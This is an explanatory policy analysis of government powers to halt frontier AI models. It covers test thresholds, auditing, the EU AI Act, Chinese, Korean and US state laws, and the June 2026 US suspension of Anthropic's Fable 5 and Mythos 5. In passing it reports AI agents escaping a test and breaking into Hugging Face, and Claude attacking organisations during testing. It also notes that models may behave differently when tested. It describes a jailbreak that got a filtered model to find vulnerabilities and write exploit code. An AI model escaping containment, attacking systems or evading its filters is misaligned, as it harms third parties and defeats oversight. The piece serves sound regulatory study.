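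Tests also go out of date. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the ExploitBench problems before, so it built another test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated versions of some alignment evaluations to Astra's system card. A statute that named a particular test would soon refer to an outdated one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as the number attached to it.

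Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

### What a failed test means

Even a good test with an agreed scoring method will often flag the wrong model if few models are truly dangerous. Suppose that 5 percent of models are over the line. A test catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

- 50 are over the line, and the test flags 45 of them;
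- 950 are not, and the test flags 95 of them;
- of the 140 models flagged, 45 are truly over the line, or about 32 percent.

A regulator who froze every flagged model would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. The test would still be useful, because only five of the 860 models that passed, or 0.6 percent, would be over the safety threshold.

A second test can make a flag much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, it will flag about 40.5 of the 45 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones, so about 81 percent of the models flagged twice (40.5 of 50) will be dangerous. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the two tests may share a flaw, such as using problems similar to those in a model's training data. The second test would also miss another 4.5 dangerous models, so a regulator shouldn't clear a model just because it passes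 a retest. A provisional order could keep a flagged model off the market while a different team ran the second test.

The result also depends heavily on the share of models assumed to be over the line. If half of all models were over it, 90 percent of those flagged by the first test alone would be too (450 out of 500). A flag on a minor update to a safe model should therefore count for less than the same flag on a model far more capable than any before it. A developer would naturally argue that its model belonged to the safer group.

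### When harm outweighs the cost of delay

A regulator does not need to be sure that a model is over the line. The usual decision rule is to halt when the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of delay:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability of a harm that the halt would prevent, H is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of the delay to the developer and its customers. Suppose a model over the safety threshold has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster if the developer releases it now, other models have no chance of causing one, and delay costs $500 million. A model flagged once has a 32 percent chance of being over the threshold, so p is 32 percent of 1 percent, or 0.32 percent. The table gives p × H for a disaster costing $1 billion, the figure in xAI's threshold, and for one costing $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

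| Test result | Chance that the model is over the line | Expected harm if the disaster costs $1 billion | Expected harm if it costs $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.6% | $0.06 million | $12 million |
| Not yet tested | 5% | $0.5 million | $100 million |
| Flagged once | 32% | $3.2 million | $643 million |
| Flagged twice | 81% | $8.1 million | $1,620 million |

At the lower stakes, no test result justifies the delay. At the higher stakes, a single flag does, even though the flagged model is twice as likely to be harmless as dangerous. Its one-in-three chance of being over the line exceeds the break-even point of 25 percent, at which the expected harm (25 percent of 1 percent of $200 billion) equals the $500 million cost of the delay.

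The 1 percent figure is the weak part of this calculation because it is invented. If the true figure were 0.1 percent, the expected harm from a model flagged once would be $64 million, and the regulator should let it go ahead. No one has the data to choose between those figures, which is the Knightian uncertainty that Carpenter and Ezell described. The cost of delay is uncertain too, because defenders could have used the withheld model to find and repair security flaws. A halt also prevents less harm if an equally capable model is already available elsewhere.

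Using the formula when setting thresholds would be better than using it in the middle of a dispute, because regulators can publish their assumptions and hear objections before any company has a release date at stake. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff had the argument as the deadline approached, and they let the reactor run at ten times the agency's limit on added risk.

### Who tests, who pays and what an auditor can verify

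Developers currently do most of the testing and decide whether they have failed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the advice. A board committee oversees the leaders, and the board can reverse their decision. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies they studied did not mention internal audit. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

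*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims and practices. Auditors would interview staff and examine training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of safety decisions and the inner workings of models. They would look at the whole organisation, since a model used internally can cause harm before anyone outside has access to it.

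The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly assess only a particular system. At the second, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception by the company, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An auditor today can therefore confirm that a developer ran a test, kept proper records or installed a filter, but may not catch a developer determined to hide a bad result.

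Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably benefit if audits became compulsory. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt their view of what audits can't yet do, since describing those limits does little to promote audits.

Another conflict of interest arises when the developer chooses and pays the auditor, because it can look for a lenient one. It would be much more tempted to do so if a bad report could freeze its next release. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body that could strip auditors of their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed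 companies in the United States. A simpler solution would be for the regulator to choose the auditor and charge all developers a fee, much as the NRC charges the industry it inspects.

A clean audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer may change the model, its software or its filters. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and that new reviews follow major releases or serious incidents. A conditional permit could similarly require the developer to report any important change and make its permission depend on a new check. If the developer refused auditors the access they needed, the regulator could freeze the release for missing information, as the FDA can with a drug trial.

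## Powers to halt AI systems in laws now in force

The European Union can impose a heavy fine on a developer that refuses to let EU testers examine its model, and it can take the model off the EU market. China can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes a security review. South Korea's science minister can order a company to end a violation. The three American states with laws on frontier AI can fine a developer but can't halt its model. None of these laws clearly allows an official to stop a training run.

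### The European Union's route to a recall

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider, usually the developer, must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. Passing the 10²⁵ threshold only triggers these duties, and the Act sets no test score or failure rate above which a company may not sell a model.

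The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU (*Article 90*, European Commission's online edition of the Act). An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so 31 experts must agree when the panel is full. The Commission may investigate after an alert but does not have to.

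The Office can also start by demanding documents under Article 91. If the answers don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so under Article 92. The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Testers may demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, so the company can't use the logs to prepare its next model for the same tests. The Commission chooses the experts and must consider whether they have had contracts with the company in the past year, which avoids the conflict of interest of a developer picking its own auditor.

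Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that ignores a request. The law is less clear about what evidence a recall requires. The Commission may request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but the only stated test for a recall is that it be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that it may request a recall without first evaluating the model. A provider would reply that a recall can't require less evidence than risk reduction. No court has ruled on the point.

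The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it requests anything. If the company offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. The procedure also resembles the NRC's bargain with FirstEnergy over Davis-Besse, but it is more formal. The Commission must adopt the commitments by decision, and it can reopen a closed case if the company breaks them, if the company gave wrong information, or if the risk changes significantly. But a regulator short of time may still accept weak promises.

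### An emergency order with an uncertain legal basis

The July regulation also lets the Commission issue a provisional order in urgent cases that threaten serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The order can keep a model off the market before the Commission opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound on first examination. The danger a model poses is not sufficient grounds by itself, but a company that has failed to reduce a systemic risk has probably broken the Act anyway. The regulation sets no maximum length for the order and no condition for lifting it.

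The first company to receive such an order would have a serious argument that the Commission lacks the power to issue it. The Commission wrote that power into its own rules, but the Act authorised it to write only "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Keeping a product off the market arguably goes beyond such arrangements. In the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the power to impose interim measures is in the statute itself. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it act sooner.

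A company also has a right to be heard. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety. Under those rules, an authority must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it gives the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts may normally see the whole file except the Commission's internal papers.

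Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher cap when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The same maximum applies to withholding information and to ignoring a recall, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for withholding information. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

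A developer that earned billions of euros from a model in Europe might prefer to pay €300 million and keep selling it. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would accumulate while a company disobeyed, but sets no rate for them. Disobeying would still be risky because the company could be fined again, and its business customers might not want to build products on a model that the Commission had told it to withdraw.

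### How far the Code of Practice reaches into training

Most leading developers have chosen to show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta did not.

Each signatory writes a safety framework that sorts serious risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The framework states which risks the company will accept, what safeguards each tier requires and when the company expects its models to reach each tier they have not yet reached. The company then assesses each model against these criteria. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, it may continue with the model's development, sale or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as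 necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

The word "development" extends this promise to training. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy by one of the drafting vice-chairs, gives the full wording. Signatories run quick tests at trigger points during development, such as after a certain amount of training computation, and do a deeper assessment if the results call for it. But they choose the trigger points and criteria themselves, and the only full assessment always required before release comes just before it. A company must send the AI Office its framework within five business days of confirming it. It need not send its report on a particular model until shortly before release, so during most of a training run the Office may have little evidence to challenge the company's decision to continue.

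A signatory that changes its framework must record how and why. This improves on frameworks that companies could quietly weaken, but a company can still raise a limit just before its next model would exceed it, provided the framework remains "state-of-the-art". The Commission would have to judge whether the framework still met that standard. If a signatory broke its own rules, the Commission could use that as evidence that the company had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks, and then request measures or impose a fine.

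The Act applies mainly to models that reach the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can't avoid it by selling only a product with the model inside. According to the same document, some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. A developer that uses a frontier model in its own offices may therefore fall under the Act, at least if those offices are in Europe. But the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the first serious test of the Act's powers has depended on that exemption.

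### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so Mätzler's date is more likely. In one set of requests, the Office asked about security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

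In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

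Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon in November that the Commission's AI Office had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Incident reports also can't cover what a developer has failed to notice, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

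Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said that in October the Commission had asked about the incidents. Either the Commission asked twice or one of the dates is wrong. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

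It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called them the law's first enforcement test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. The agents escaped during testing, which the research exemption may protect. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe, because the company would then have had a duty to manage its risks. If the company had never released the model, the exemption looks like a good defence.

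By early December the Office had asked many questions but had not halted any AI system. That is not slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over large online platforms, and that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. But OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, and only the provisional order could work nearly that fast.

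Staffing will also limit the Office. The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A few dozen developers need less supervision than the NRC's 104 reactors, but the Office has to examine products that change every few months.

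### China's review before release

China is the only one of these jurisdictions where officials routinely review a model before the public can use it. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. A company offering such a service must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the filing is a conditional permit. The company tests its model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which checks them before the national office decides.

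The tests have published pass marks, whereas OpenAI published none for Astra. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The last rule stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

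The Chinese tests mostly look for content that violates "core socialist values", discriminates, infringes people's rights or breaks commercial rules. A model could score well on all of them and still be able to attack a power grid. The pass marks show that a regulator can write a numerical threshold into a release procedure, but they don't show how to measure dangerous capabilities.

Officials keep some power over a service after its release. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn it and order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. The Measures don't cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public,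 so they don't restrict training or internal use. They also don't provide for a freeze on all of a company's new services, like the one that SEPA imposed on the four power groups in 2007. But each new public service needs a filing, so officials could achieve much the same result by delaying the applications.

### South Korea's order to stop a violation

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of very large systems throughout their life cycle, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's.

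Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate a suspected violation and, if it finds one, order the company to stop or correct it. This is a kind of suspension power, triggered by a breach of the law rather than a dangerous test result. If a company sold a model without assessing its risks, the ministry could presumably order it to suspend sales until it had done so. It is doubtful that the ministry could halt a training run on the same ground, although the duty to manage risks covers the whole life cycle.

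A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposed any. The fine is too small to make a large developer obey, so it would do so only to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

### Three American states without a stop order

California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety disclosures and report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). The heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.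 They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, which the Chinese rules do not cover.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The EU's maximum penalty for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million. A company can violate SB 53 by breaking its own framework, so a promise to halt development has some legal force in California. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, and most frameworks already promised little.

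New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the Californian law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes both states' approach as "trust but verify", but neither state requires independent audits, so verification depends largely on what companies disclose.

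Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), no other American jurisdiction requires this. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own framework. But no Illinois agency can freeze a model because of a bad audit, just as no agency in California or New York can freeze one because of a bad incident report.

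CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft bill closely tracks the state laws. Lawmakers can agree on disclosure without agreeing on how much risk is too much, and they reached this consensus partly by dropping the provisions that would have forbidden some models.

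### The provisions that did not survive

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a way to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Before the final vote, lawmakers removed a provision that would have created a state agency for frontier models.

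Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. These are reasonable criticisms of the bill's threshold but weak arguments against a power to stop dangerous models, since the bill's gap could be fixed by covering more of the small ones. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which contains neither the shutdown requirement nor the ban.

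The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter regulation, praised the bill in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) for offering recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. The group also wanted agencies to be able to set binding safety standards, so that companies would have to do more than keep promises they had written themselves.

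MultiState (2025) noted in October that New York Governor Hochul could ask for amendments before signing RAISE to bring it closer to SB 53, and she did. The final law has no ban on risky releases, and its maximum fines are a tenth of those in the bill the legislature passed.

Supporters of the change could fairly say that "unreasonable risk" gives developers little guidance about which models they may release. Courts apply similarly vague standards in negligence cases, but usually after an accident, when they can see what went wrong. Even the stronger bills would not have let an agency halt a model on its own authority, because in both states the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge.

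| Law | Status in December 2026 | When can officials halt a model? | Does this reach training? | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against model providers since 2 August 2026 | When "necessary and appropriate", or provisionally in urgent cases after a prima facie finding of an infringement | Only indirectly, through signatories' promises in the Code of Practice | Evaluations, binding commitments, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
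| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Before release, if a public service has not completed its filing, and later if the provider refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious | No | Warnings, orders to correct, blocking of foreign services |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines | After finding a violation, by ordering the company to stop it | Doubtful | Investigations, fines of up to 30 million won |
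| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No such power | No | Published frameworks, incident reports, fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No such power | No | Published frameworks, incident reports, fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026 | No such power | No | Published frameworks, incident reports, independent audits, fines |

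## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the federal government took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline by sending Anthropic a letter. Anthropic switched off both models within five hours of receiving it, and the Commerce Department lifted the order 18 days later. No American state can halt a model under its frontier AI law. Much of the public record is Anthropic's own account, because the department gave no detailed reasons.

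### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and fix software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

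Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also uneasy about the growing list of Mythos users, which included a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China.

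On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic says it told officials that the jailbreak was minor, and they may well have taken that as a refusal.

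Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere access to either model, including its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. and kept its other models available.

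### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

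Anthropic has stronger public evidence about the jailbreak, because it named the models it tested, while officials offered only descriptions. But a cautious official could reply that such a powerful model was safe to sell only because of its filters, so any flaw in them was a reason to look for more serious ones. That would justify a pause for testing, but it doesn't explain why the order singled out foreigners or why it covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was never on general sale.

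Worry about who was using Mythos would explain both. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity, as Gizmodo noted. According to one report, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account had a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported.

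### Whether using a model is an export

Export-control law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never on this scale.

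Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A provision of the Commerce Department's regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

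The main legal difficulty is that customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to foreign remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

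The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

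The order was also much wider than the military-intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries. Lutnick's letter required the same licence for Canadian civilians as for Russian intelligence officers.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the department's authority was at least plausible. He wrote that the law applies best to model weights, but that Anthropic's weights never leave its servers, so controlling them would affect only its foreign employees. He suggested that the department might instead be controlling dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Bloomberg later published the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The remaining argument is that using a model amounts to exporting it, which the department's own earlier opinions make hard to defend. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute,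 told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge reviews it, so the department can still make the same legal claim against another company.

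### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no one knows how to build these, and Anthropic had said the same when it launched Fable 5.

Anthropic's eventual fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reported that it blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99 percent figure applies only to the Amazon technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block jailbreaks that no one has found yet.

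The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the Commerce Department's order is harder to justify.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and it was not clear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and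 Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

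He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. As reported, none of the three commitments includes a measurable standard, and the second covers much more than the fault Amazon found. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research, though some of this continued existing work. Anthropic's best product was already offline during the negotiations, so the company had even more reason than FirstEnergy had at Davis-Besse to agree to whatever officials wanted.

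### The order against the five questions

A private report triggered the suspension, and there was no published threshold that Fable 5 could have failed. CAISI already tested frontier models, but Hoefer points out that no public standard linked its findings to restrictions. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Other developers could not have used this as a threshold without knowing how officials measured a model's level.

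Lutnick signed the order without a hearing. Kessler said that no other department had reviewed it and that the law did not require such a review. Emergency powers elsewhere can be just as abrupt, but the FDA must give written reasons after imposing a clinical hold, and EU authorities must hold a prompt hearing after taking an emergency measure. Lutnick did not promise Anthropic written reasons or a later hearing.

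The order formally barred only foreign access, but in effect it stopped all customers from using the models. Because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, it risked keeping some of the researchers who could fix the problem away from the model. It didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training new ones.

The order had no end date and no release condition. Sacks came closest to stating one when he wrote publicly that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and the government would then lift the control, InfoQ (2026) reported, but he did not say what would count as a fix. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to rescind the order, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to correct the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration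 Regulations*, 2026). The government could have answered most of the letter's twelve questions in advance by publishing a procedure.

Anthropic has since proposed part of such a procedure. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. The June outline had no cut-off score at which a developer must withdraw a model, so the scale could not yet be used to trigger a freeze.

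### The case for the order and the case against

A senior White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A Commerce spokesman pointed out that the department had resolved its concerns about Mythos within two weeks. Kessler thought the order would help in later cases, because companies now know that his bureau can limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary testing process in the president's executive order of 2 June. That helps the government, but the process is not really voluntary if companies join it for fear of an export ban.

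Hoefer says a government can control a model only if it gives adversaries something new, or control any sensitive capability, even one available elsewhere. The second approach is broader, but he takes it seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. In June, both sides used the first test. Officials compared the models themselves and found Mythos more dangerous than anything else on sale. Anthropic compared the jailbreak's output with what was already available and found nothing new. Both findings could be right, and a threshold written beforehand would have settled which comparison counted.

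More than 40 security specialists, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They argued that it hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and complained of market uncertainty (Defense One, 2026). In Congress, Representative Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute.

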